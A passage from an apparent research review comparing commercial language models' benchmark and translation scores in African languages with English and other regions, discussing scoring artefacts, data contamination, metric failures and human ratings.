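GPT-4o's Swahili scores are within about two points of its French scores. On this evidence, a company satisfied with the model in French has little reason to avoid using it in Swahili. In Ewe, the model solved 22 of 250 mathematics problems and did only somewhat better than guessing on the other tests. The languages with the least text on the web have the lowest scores.

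The translators into Ewe, Wolof and Lingala worked from French, while the others worked from English. The knowledge questions in those three languages therefore went through two translations, from English to French and then into the African language, and either could introduce errors. Ewe and Wolof are so far behind that translation errors can't account for much of their shortfall, but the extra step makes the comparison with English slightly unfair to them.

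The Lingala inference scores are most likely the result of a fault in the test file, perhaps labels that no longer match their sentence pairs. GPT-4o scored 61.0 on the Lingala knowledge questions and 51.2 on mathematics, both respectable by the standards of the table, but 32.7 on inference, where guessing would score 33.3. Four other systems, including one trained on Lingala text, scored between 32.0 and 33.5 on the same pairs. All five stayed at the level of guessing when Adelani and colleagues had the pairs machine-translated into English. Weakness in Lingala could not plausibly bring five such different systems to the same score.

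The possible fault also affects AfroBench-Lite. Without Ewe and Twi, the *IrokoBench* results cover the same 14 languages as AfroBench-Lite, and their averages are 66.3, 63.1 and 57.3, exactly the figures in the first table. These must be the same runs, so the two benchmarks are not independent evidence on inference, knowledge or mathematics. Without Lingala, GPT-4o's inference average rises from 66.3 to 68.9 and the gap shrinks from 22.9 to 20.3 points.

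GPT-4o scored 84.0 on the English mathematics problems in *IrokoBench* and 88.8 in AfroBench-Lite. Apparently Ojo and colleagues chose the best prompt for English separately, while *IrokoBench* used one prompt for all languages. With a single prompt, the mathematics gap over the 14 languages is 26.7 points instead of 31.5.

### African languages beside other regions

*mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash across the world's regions. Azime and colleagues took the regional averages in their readiness report from this benchmark. Its topic-classification sentences and reading passages come from FLORES-200, so any translation errors there carry over. Beyene and colleagues ran each task once, with the prompt that had worked best in AfroBench. The table gives accuracy for selected regions.

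| Region | Topic, GPT-4o | Topic, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Reading, GPT-4o | Reading, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.6 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 80.5 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| South-East Asia | 80.9 | 84.5 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
| South Asia | 82.1 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| East Asia | 87.2 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 85.9 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 87.5 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 87.2 |

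Africa has the lowest score in every column. In reading comprehension, GPT-4o scores 5.4 points higher than Gemini in western, northern and southern Europe but 6.8 points lower in Africa, so a buyer who relied on the European results would choose the weaker model for Africa.

GPT-4o's topic classification score for African languages is 83.0 in AfroBench-Lite and 69.6 here, a drop similar to Gemini's. Most of the drop probably comes from the wider set of languages, so the small 6.2-point gap in topic classification applies to languages like Hausa and Zulu. Over the wider set, GPT-4o scores 17.9 points below the average for western, northern and southern Europe.

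Gemini's average reading comprehension score was 87.8 in Indo-European languages, 84.6 in Afroasiatic languages, 73.4 in Atlantic–Congo languages (the branch of Niger–Congo that includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu) and 58.0 in Nilotic languages, which include Luo and Dinka. These averages leave out more than 90 languages for which Beyene and colleagues had no speech recordings, so the true averages are probably lower.

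Gemini identified the language of a text correctly 80.0% of the time for African languages and 97.9% of the time for western, northern and southern European ones. GPT-4o scored 69.6% and 98.4%. Software that used GPT-4o to send each message to a speaker of the right language would often misroute messages in African languages.

Africa's last place also depends on which languages are tested. The topic dataset has only about five languages from the Americas and Oceania, two of them creoles, while the inference dataset in *mSTEB* has 11, including Indigenous languages such as Otomi and Wixarika. On the inference dataset, GPT-4o scored 49.1 for the Americas and Oceania, 61.8 for Africa and 84.8 for western, northern and southern Europe.

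### Fine-tuned baselines

All these comparisons are with other languages. A developer also needs to know whether a smaller model with training for the task would do better than the API. Ojo and colleagues put the average lead of their fine-tuned baselines at about 11.5 points, over the tasks for which training data exist. (The twelve scores they print give about 13 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.)

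Nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's deficit comes from four tasks. The baselines lead by 43.9 points in named entity recognition, 26.6 in labelling parts of speech, 24.5 in restoring accents and 19.7 in intent classification. The gaps are smaller on the other tasks, and the topic classification scores are nearly equal, at 74.8 for GPT-4o and 74.4 for the baseline. The first three tasks require output in a rigid form, such as a tag for every word or the same sentence with only its accents changed. A fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of correctly formatted answers, while a prompted model has to infer the format from a short instruction. Some of the deficit therefore has little to do with African languages. Running GPT-4o on English data for the same tasks would show how much, but AfroBench-Lite leaves these three tasks out.

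Fine-tuning doesn't always need labelled data in the target language. For *IrokoBench*, Adelani and colleagues trained AfroXLMR-76L, a 76-language version of AfroXLMR, on 400,000 inference pairs, all in English. It scored 65.7 across the 16 African languages, compared with 64.3 for GPT-4o. The model has 559 million parameters and runs on modest hardware. It works because its developers had already trained it on unlabelled text in all 16 languages, so it only had to transfer the task from English.

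### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting is a cheaper remedy than fine-tuning, and for labelling tasks it does little. Ojo and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, or eight for mathematics, with these results over all the African languages in each task:

| Task | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, with examples | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
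| Topic classification | 72.5 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Intent classification | 74.0 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 73.4 |
| Hate speech | 63.5 | 69.3 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Natural language inference | 64.3 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.1 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge questions | 60.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 49.8 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Averaged over all 15 tasks, examples raised GPT-4o's score by less than two points. They helped most where the instructions don't fully specify the task, as in the hate speech task, which separates merely abusive posts from posts that attack a group. Gemini labelled a Yoruba tweet calling Igbo people brainless as abuse when given no examples, but correctly labelled it as hate when given five. In mathematics, the examples show the model how to set out its steps in the language of the question. With eight examples, GPT-4o correctly answered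 25 to the problem about Ryan's flowers.

Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered Gemini's score from 62.0 to 35.9 on inference and from 53.0 to 24.4 on reading comprehension, about what guessing would score. The examples probably changed the form of its replies so that the scoring program could no longer recognise the answers, since five solved questions are unlikely to make a model lose its ability to read Swahili. If so, the low scores are weak evidence of how well Gemini understands the languages. The same problem affects the evidence on whether the gap is closing.

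### Whether the gap has narrowed

The strongest evidence of narrowing comes from 2024. Adelani and colleagues ran three generations of OpenAI models on *IrokoBench* with the same questions and the same set of prompts:

| Model | English | African average | Gap (points) | Errors per English error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 71.9 | 30.2 | 41.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 84.6 | 52.9 | 31.7 | 3.1 |
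| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 86.9 | 59.0 | 27.9 | 3.1 |

The African average nearly doubled and its gap with English, measured in points, fell by a third, which is a real improvement for users. Some of the narrowing was bound to happen because a model that already scores 85 in English has little room to improve. The error rate in African languages, relative to that in English, was slightly higher at the end than at the beginning.

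The next step looks like further progress. On AfroBench-Lite the average gap fell from 19.1 points for GPT-4o to 14.0 for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released eight months later. But the African average rose only from 66.0 to 67.0. The rest of the change came from English, where the average fell from 85.1 to 81.0. The changes by task show where:

| Task | Change in English score | Change in African average |
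|---|---|---|
| Intent classification | +1.6 | +6.0 |
| Topic classification | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Natural language inference | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Translation | +2.9 | +3.7 |
| Mathematics | −6.4 | +2.6 |
| Reading comprehension | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Knowledge questions | −16.6 | −2.9 |

GPT-4.1 scored 17 points below its predecessor on school questions in English, but other entries in the same table suggest that its ability did not fall that much. On English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.0, while Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open model, scored 93.4. Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, solved 97.6% of the English mathematics problems, the best result of any model, but scored exactly 25.0 on reading comprehension and 11.2 on knowledge questions. Both of those tasks offer four options, so random guessing would score about 25.

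A difference in scoring method would explain this. When researchers run an open model on their own computers, the standard evaluation software can calculate the probability that the model gives to each option and take the most probable one, so there is always a valid answer. An API usually returns only text, and a program has to find the chosen option in it. The program may count a reply as wrong if it restates the question, gives an explanation first or quotes the answer without its letter. Ojo and colleagues write that they used the same method for open and commercial models, but the pattern of scores is hard to explain without a difference of this kind. In English reading comprehension, four open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families scored between 93.2 and 93.7, while the four commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, scored between 63.0 and 84.3.

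*mSTEB* uses the same reading dataset, so it can serve as a check on AfroBench-Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 87.2 in *mSTEB* on the languages of western, northern and southern Europe, about 24 points above its English score in AfroBench-Lite. Its African average was 77.0, against 56.8 in AfroBench-Lite, even though *mSTEB* covers more African languages. The scoring problem therefore probably lowered Gemini's results in African languages as well as in English, and neither AfroBench-Lite figure for its reading comprehension is reliable enough to quote.

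Scores can also vary widely with the test set-up, even for the same or nearly the same model. Lugha-Llama, an open model adapted to African languages, scores 43.6 on English topic classification in AfroBench-Lite. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports 80.5 on the same English sentences for one version of that model, with five examples in the prompt.

The results for intent, topic, inference and translation appear sound. Across these four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 83.7 in English and 67.8 in the African languages, and GPT-4.1 averaged 84.8 and 71.0. With the suspect tasks excluded, the gap narrowed by about two points, from 15.9 to 13.8, rather than by five. Most of that came from intent classification, where the gap fell from 7.8 to 3.4.

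Google's models improved more. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 62.8 in the African languages and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 66.5, although Flash is the cheaper line. Over the same four tasks, the gap between English and the African languages fell from 17.1 to 12.8 points. In topic classification it fell to 1.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 204 sentences per language. (Ojo and colleagues report an English average of 79.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash over all seven tasks, but the seven scores beside it average 81.6.) In mathematics, where neither model's score looks faulty, Gemini's African average rose by 9.8 points and its English score by 6.0.

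### Newer models

Most of the benchmark evidence stops at models from early 2025. The AfroBench project page lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as its leaders, and the newest commercial models among the AfroBench-Lite results in Azime and colleagues' readiness report are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025. There appear to be no published topic-classification scores in African languages for GPT-5 or GPT-6, Claude 5, or Gemini 3 or 4. *AfriqueLLM* reports topic scores for many African languages in 2026, but for small open models.

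*AfrIFact* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on checking claims against evidence, with "not enough information" as one of the possible verdicts. GPT-5.2 scored 97.5 in English and averaged 81.9 across ten African languages, a gap of 15.6 points. It made about seven errors in the African languages for every one in English. The gap is 16.4 points in a second set of scores from the same table.

Swahili, which leads the African languages in *IrokoBench*, came last in *AfrIFact* at 71.2, behind Wolof at 79.2 and Twi at 78.0. Either GPT-5.2 is unexpectedly weak in Swahili, or the claims are harder in some languages than in others, in which case language alone doesn't explain the gap with English. Supplying evidence raised GPT-5.2's score in Zulu from 69.2 to 82.0 but lowered it in Twi from 91.5 to 78.0. *AfrIFact* shows that a model from late 2025 still makes far more mistakes in African languages than in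 English on at least one task, but not whether the gap has narrowed, because nobody ran GPT-4o on the same claims in the same way.

The newest models appear in a study of harmful text. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and other models on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages and on English versions of the same prompts. The models had to decide whether each prompt was safe or unsafe and assign it to one of ten categories of harm.

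On the safe-or-unsafe task, the commercial models did well in African languages, except for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored about 15 points lower than in English. The best open model, which has nine billion parameters and was adapted to African languages, reached an F1 of 90.6. These results fit the pattern from topic classification, since a request for help with fraud usually contains several words that identify it as unsafe.

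The models did much worse at sorting prompts by category. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 averaged an F1 of 54 in the African languages, and Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 50. Claude Opus 5 reached 85 on intellectual property, while no model exceeded 17 on "ethical and moral risk" or 33 on "systemic risks". Language is probably not the main reason, because Sunflower, an open model adapted to African languages, scored only 58 in English and 55 in the African languages. The categories overlap, and the task allows only one answer per prompt. The human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the categories, but they had detailed guidelines, and those with low agreement had to review their labels.

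The *AFRIGUARD* prompts are also tidier than real messages. The AI model Grok 3 wrote them in English, Google Translate put them into the African languages, and native speakers corrected the result. People who write to a chatbot in Wolof or Hausa misspell words, leave out tone marks and mix in French or English. Among the benchmarks in this section, only AfroBench includes much of this kind of writing, in the tweets that make up its sentiment and hate speech data.

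### Overlap with training data

If a model's training data included the test questions, the measured gap could be too wide or too narrow. The *IrokoBench* questions are translations of English test sets that had been public for years, and the topic and reading questions use sentences from English Wikipedia. A model is far more likely to have been trained on the English originals than on the Ewe versions. If it memorized some of the English answers, its English score would be too high and the gap would look wider than it is.

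The risk is different for newer models because the African-language versions are now also public, on the sites where companies collect training data. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on the Hausa questions and answers, which could shrink its gap without improving its Hausa. New questions that native speakers write and keep private would avoid both problems, but the results would be harder for others to check.

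### Uneven coverage of languages

AfroBench covers 64 languages, but 44 of them appear in five or fewer of its datasets and 13 appear in ten or more. Yoruba appears in 21, Hausa and Igbo in 19 each, and Swahili in 18. An average over all the tasks therefore mostly reflects performance on the languages with the most test data, which also tend to have the most text for companies to train on.

AfroBench-Lite and *IrokoBench* include only languages that have all the datasets, so that tasks can be compared fairly. This limits them to fairly well-served languages, none of which are Nilo-Saharan. Umbundu, which has about seven million speakers, appears in AfroBench only in topic classification and translation. These benchmarks do not show whether a commercial model can follow a paragraph in Umbundu, and the topic classification score is a poor guide because models' scores drop least on that task.

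## Translation benchmarks and human judgement

Translation has one of the widest gaps in AfroBench-Lite, and the gap has barely narrowed as the models have improved. The table shows Ojo and colleagues' chrF++ scores for translation from English or French.

| Model | "English" | African average | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.1 | 44.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 49.6 | 23.5 |
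| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 43.6 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 |

Ojo and colleagues report a score for English in a test of translation from English, but do not define it. It is almost certainly the score for translating English into French, because their FLORES-200 charts cover only African languages and French, and ChatGPT scored 71.1 from English into French on the same sentences in 2023. The gap is therefore between translation into French and translation into African languages.

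Meta's NLLB scores suggest how much the target language itself affects chrF++. In the 2023 tests by Robinson and colleagues, NLLB scored 69.7 when translating into French and averaged 42.8 when translating into seven of AfroBench-Lite's languages. This 26.9-point gap is as wide as GPT-4o's, although Meta built NLLB to translate languages like these. Some of the gap comes from worse translation and some from the way chrF++ works, and the score alone can't separate the two.

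### Into and out of African languages

The full AfroBench scores translation in both directions, averaged over four datasets:

| System | Into African languages | Out of African languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 40.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.6 | 41.7 | 4.1 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) | 40.4 | 47.8 | 7.4 |

The wording of the prompt matters little here. GPT-4o scored 35.1 into African languages with its best prompt and averaged 34.4 over three prompts.

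Writing a language takes more knowledge than reading it. A model translating from Swahili into English can often work out a sentence from the words it knows, the names and the context, and it then writes in the language it has seen most. When it translates into Swahili, it has to get the form of every word right. For example, it must choose the verb prefix that agrees with the subject's noun class, even though a reader who doesn't recognise the prefix can usually still follow the sentence.

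The scores may also exaggerate the difference in quality between translating into English and translating out of it. English has few word endings, so two good English translations tend to share more text than two good Zulu ones. A model's training data may also include the English reference translations.

For *mSTEB*, Beyene and colleagues also tested translation on FLORES-200 in both directions. Azime and colleagues reprint the regional averages as pairs of numbers without saying which direction comes first. GPT-4o's pair for Africa, 41.0 and 30.5, fits the AfroBench results only if the first number is for translation into English. On that reading, the chrF++ scores are:

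| Region | GPT-4o, into English | GPT-4o, out of English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, into English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 41.0 | 30.5 | 46.2 | 32.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 49.0 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 42.9 |
| South-East Asia | 51.8 | 38.5 | 57.6 | 42.1 |
| South Asia | 54.2 | 34.2 | 59.6 | 39.2 |
| East Asia | 56.3 | 33.7 | 57.4 | 32.8 |
| West and Central Asia | 58.6 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 45.9 |
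| Eastern Europe | 62.4 | 49.2 | 63.9 | 51.1 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 64.9 | 56.5 | 66.2 | 56.9 |

Only the columns for translation into English allow a fair comparison between regions, and Africa comes last in both. GPT-4o scores 23.9 points lower for African languages than for those of western, northern and southern Europe, and Gemini scores 20.0 points lower.

The other two columns are misleading. Gemini scores 32.8 translating into East Asian languages and 32.0 translating into African ones, but it answers reading questions far better in East Asian languages, so it is unlikely to write Chinese or Japanese as badly as Umbundu. Chinese and Japanese sentences contain few characters, and a single different character breaks many of the sequences that chrF++ counts.

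GPT-4o's average into African languages is also 13 points lower here than in AfroBench-Lite, again because *mSTEB* covers many more of them.

### Commercial models beside dedicated translation systems

On AfroBench, NLLB beat GPT-4o by 5.3 points when translating into African languages and by 7.1 points when translating out of them. Including worked examples in the prompt closes part of that gap. In a separate comparison, five examples raised GPT-4o's score from 31.5 to 33.9 into African languages and from 41.0 to 43.3 out of them.

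Newer commercial models have caught up on at least one kind of text. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe et al., 2026) presents a test built from 230 open-access scientific papers. Science communicators wrote a plain-language summary of each paper, and professional translators put the summaries into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and Zulu. Where a language had no word for a concept, the translators created one. The researchers had planned to translate whole papers, but the translators reported that scientific text took them up to ten times as long as ordinary text.

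The main metric was SSA-COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations in African languages. It uses the source text, the output and the reference translation to predict the rating a person would give. The table shows its average scores across the six languages, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Into African languages | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB 1.3B, as released | 65.2 | 66.6 |
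| NLLB 1.3B, fine-tuned on the science texts | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 63.5 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no examples | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ten examples | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 61.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.4, ten examples | 67.8 | 68.7 |

With no examples, GPT-5.4 translated from the African languages better than NLLB did, but into them worse. With ten examples, it scored higher than even the fine-tuned NLLB in both directions, though only by 0.6 points into African languages. The prompts with examples used a different template, and Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the template affected the commercial models more than the choice of examples did. A developer who sends GPT-5.4 a bare request to translate into Zulu may get a much worse result than the model can produce, but adding ten examples to every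 request costs more.

The biggest improvement between generations was in translation into Amharic, a language that OpenAI's older models split into very many tokens. With examples, GPT-4o scored 52.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 66.6. The score for translation into Luganda rose only from 68.0 to 70.6.

On whole documents, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each averaged 48.3, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored between 32 and 35. TranslateGemma, an open translation model with 12 billion parameters, scored 44.0. The new models' lower scores on documents than on sentences don't necessarily mean that they translate documents worse, because SSA-COMET was trained mainly on ratings of short texts. NLLB has no score on this test. It translates one sentence at a time, so it is poorly suited to documents where a pronoun refers to an earlier paragraph.

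NLLB's main advantage is that it takes little computing power to run. In *AfriNLLB*, Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026) removed four of the twelve decoder layers (which write the translation) from the 600-million-parameter version and retrained it on about 1.6 million sentence pairs. Stored at lower numerical precision, the smaller model ran about 2.4 times as fast as the original. Its average chrF++ on FLORES-200 rose from 47.9 to 50.1 for translation from English and from 56.2 to 57.0 for translation into English. These averages include French, Spanish, Portuguese and standard Arabic, so they overstate the quality in African languages. The study tested no commercial model, but it shows that an organisation with one graphics card could run its own translator for Hausa or Wolof.

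Google Translate, a commercial service but not a chat API, also does well in at least one language where chat models are weak. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange compared several systems for translating training data into Wolof and chose Google Translate. Two native speakers rated 50 of its translations and gave average scores of 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. This is a small sample of one kind of text, but the scores are much better than one would expect for Wolof from GPT-4o's average of 39.5 on *IrokoBench*.

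### Languages with fewer resources

Most of these results cover languages that already have some translation data. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 43 languages of Ghana, few of which had appeared in any earlier translation test. The researchers collected 300 parallel verses per language from a Bible website, the only source they found with text in so many Ghanaian languages. They describe scoring a fixed sample of 200 verses per language, but other parts of the paper give the number scored as 300. No person rated the translations.

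| Model | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K2 (best open model) | 16.5 | 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B (lowest overall) | 4.2 | 19.9 |

The three commercial models lead clearly on BLEU, but Moore and colleagues never state whether the models translated into or out of English. They call the Ghanaian text the reference, which implies translation from English, but the scores look more like translation into English. Mistral 7B, a small model with little or no knowledge of these languages, has a chrF of 19.9. In 2023, ChatGPT scored only about 11 when translating into Wolof or Luganda, while GPT-3.5 scored about 22 for nearly worthless translations from Zulu into English. Useless English output therefore scores a chrF of roughly 20.

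If the models did translate into English, the choice of text matters because the English Bible appears many times in any large collection of web text. A model that identifies a verse from a few names could reproduce it without being able to translate the rest. Gemini's BLEU is only 4.6 points below its chrF, where the usual difference is 15 to 25, which is consistent with a model that reproduces some verses word for word and fails on others. Moore and colleagues warn that the Bible text may have been in the training data. They also report that Siwu, which has few speakers, scored higher than Twi. They attribute this to the quality of the Bible translation, but some verses may also be better known.

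The study's main conclusion is that no model combined high scores with consistency across the 43 languages. It measured consistency as the inverse of the standard deviation of a model's scores. A model that fails in every language therefore counts as consistent, while one that has learned Twi but not Nkonya does not. Because the measure favours weak models, the finding is weaker evidence about reliability than it seems.

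The evidence on Fongbe, also called Fon, is clearer because people rated the translations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on translation from English into Hausa and Fongbe. On a five-point scale, the Hausa translations received average ratings between 4.0 and 4.5, and the Fongbe translations received averages between 1.0, the lowest possible, and 2.2. The Hausa translations had chrF++ scores between 36 and 40 on the largest sample, so translations that speakers consider good can have scores that look poor beside those for French.

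Some languages have no scores. About half of Namibian households speak a dialect of Oshiwambo at home, but Küpers (2026) reports in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator do not list the language. NLLB does not include it either. Chat models will write something that looks like Oshiwambo when asked, but nobody had measured its quality. Küpers plans a 600-item test in two of the dialects that will include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

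### How a correct translation can score low

Suppose that a test asks for "The meeting has been postponed until next week" in Swahili and gives this reference:

*Mkutano umeahirishwa hadi wiki ijayo.*

A model answers:

*Kikao kimeahirishwa mpaka juma lijalo.*

Both translations are correct. *Mkutano* and *kikao* both mean "meeting", *hadi* and *mpaka* both mean "until", and *wiki* and *juma* both mean "week". The verb is the same, but its prefix changes from *u-* to *ki-* to agree with *kikao*, and "next" changes from *ijayo* to *lijalo* to agree with *juma*. The two sentences share only the full stop, so BLEU is 0.

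chrF does better because most of the verb matches. The table gives precision and recall for each length of character sequence.

| Sequence length | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24/34 | 24/33 |
| 2 | 16 | 16/33 | 16/32 |
| 3 | 10 | 10/32 | 10/31 |
| 4 | 8 | 8/31 | 8/30 |
| 5 | 7 | 7/30 | 7/29 |
| 6 | 6 | 6/29 | 6/28 |

Average precision is 0.367 and average recall is 0.379, so

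chrF = 5 × 0.367 × 0.379 / (4 × 0.367 + 0.379) ≈ 0.38

This flawless translation scores 38 out of 100. In Swahili and other Bantu languages, changing one noun can alter several other words in the sentence, whereas in English the rest of the sentence would stay the same.

Automatic metrics also penalise missing tone marks. One of AfroBench's example sentences in Yoruba, *Ṣùgbọ́n síbẹ̀síbẹ̀, Màmá ò gbàgbọ́*, means "But even so, Mama did not believe". Many people would type it without the marks, as *Sugbon sibesibe, Mama o gbagbo*. All five words differ, so the unmarked version again scores 0 on BLEU, and about 11 on chrF. Some penalty is fair, because *ò* marks the negative here and *ó* would mean "he" or "she", but most Yoruba readers would understand the sentence from context.

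The score also depends on how a file stores the marks. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, allows *à* as a single character or as an *a* followed by a separate accent. If the reference stored all its marks separately, the same unmarked sentence would score about 20. Files that look identical on screen can therefore produce different scores unless the researcher converts them to the same form, as Adjovi and colleagues did.

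To know what a good score is, researchers need to score a second human translation against the first. Küpers plans to do this for 30 items in each dialect, with two translators working separately, and to publish both versions. If the translators' versions scored 45 against each other, a model that scored 43 would be doing very well.

### Learned metrics

The COMET family of metrics, which includes SSA-COMET and AfriCOMET, avoids the problem of word choice by scoring meaning instead of spelling. Masakhane's researchers trained AfriCOMET on ratings in 13 African languages.

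The Fongbe results show how a learned metric can fail in a language it does not cover. Adjovi and colleagues used standard COMET and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in the output with those in the reference. Both rely on XLM-RoBERTa, a model whose 100 training languages include Hausa but not Fongbe. The table shows scores on 2,500 sentences per language.

| Language | Model | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | BERTScore |
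|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2 | 18.6 | 0.356 | 0.880 |
| Fongbe | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 0.365 | 0.884 |
| Fongbe | GPT-4o Mini | 1.9 | 9.0 | 0.375 | 0.860 |
| Fongbe | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.432 | 0.832 |
| Hausa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.8 | 40.4 | 0.597 | 0.878 |
| Hausa | GPT-4o Mini | 14.2 | 38.4 | 0.587 | 0.876 |
| Hausa | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5 | 38.5 | 0.584 | 0.877 |
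| Hausa | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2 | 20.7 | 0.450 | 0.845 |

In Fongbe, COMET ranks the four models in the reverse of their BLEU order. It gives the best score to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose Fongbe was so bad that Adjovi and colleagues did not ask people to rate it. BERTScore rates Claude slightly higher in Fongbe than in Hausa, although raters found the Hausa translations good and the Fongbe ones poor. Adjovi and colleagues traced this to XLM-RoBERTa, which gives all texts within each of these languages nearly identical embeddings (cosine similarity above 0.99), so comparing them produces a high score whatever the translation's content.

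SSA-COMET covers African languages much better, but it can overrate translations. Abdulmumin and colleagues found three open models that scored well on it while their chrF scores dropped sharply, because the models wrote fluent text that didn't translate the source. They recommend reporting a spelling-based score such as chrF beside a learned one such as SSA-COMET, so that readers can spot this problem from a wide gap between the two.

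A wide difference can also point to a fault in chrF, the spelling-based score. When Abdulmumin and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB on the science texts, it scored a chrF of 66.3 into Hausa and only 17.5 into Yoruba. SSA-COMET, a metric trained on African languages, gave 62.8 for Hausa and 67.0 for Yoruba, so the Yoruba can hardly be as bad as its chrF suggests. The low chrF most likely comes from differences in tone marks or in how the files store them. Neither score should be used alone for Yoruba.

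Scores from different COMET models also aren't on the same scale. Moslem and colleagues report average AfriCOMET scores of about 70 for translation from English and about 20 for translation from French into Lingala and Wolof. The chrF++ scores for the same translations differ much less, at about 50 and 35. AfriCOMET may be unreliable for Lingala or Wolof, so the score of 20 is weak evidence that the translations from French are that much worse.

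### Language models as judges

Some researchers now ask a chat model to find the errors in a translation. Abdulmumin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judges to assess the translated documents for accuracy, fluency and the links between sentences. Of the accuracy errors that the judges flagged in the commercial models' output, 77 to 80% were mistranslations, 13 to 17% were omissions and 5 to 7% were additions. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that scientific vocabulary is the main weakness, which fits a test where some of the correct terms were new.

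The error counts call for caution for two reasons. First, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged its own output, and GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, one of the systems it judged. Second, a judge has to know the language. A model that doesn't know the correct Luganda word for "enzyme" may accept the wrong one from another model, which would make the error count too low in the languages where models are weakest. Omissions are easier to catch because a judge can notice a missing sentence without understanding every word. Abdulmumin and colleagues report how often the two judges agreed and treat the absolute counts as dependent on the judge. However, agreement would not reveal errors that both judges missed, and the study did not have native speakers rate the output as a check.

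### Human raters

Among the studies published since 2023 that this section covers, only two had people rate the translations, and each used 50 sentences per language.

| Study | Commercial systems | Text | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojo and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | FLORES-200, news and other sets | chrF++ |
| Beyene and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | FLORES-200 | chrF++ |
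| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bible verses | BLEU, chrF |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Science summaries | SSA-COMET, chrF, model judges |
| Moslem and colleagues | None | FLORES-200 | BLEU, chrF++, COMET |
| Adjovi and colleagues | GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sentences from the web | Five metrics, three raters per language |
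| Lecorvé and colleagues | Google Translate | Training data for chat models | Two native speakers |

Adjovi and colleagues wanted to know whether the automatic scores agree with people. In Fongbe, the raters put the three commercial models in the same order as BLEU and chrF++ did. In Hausa, every automatic metric put Claude first and the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini. The paper reports these results as a rank correlation of 1.0 for Fongbe and 0.5 for Hausa. With three systems, the formula is

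ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

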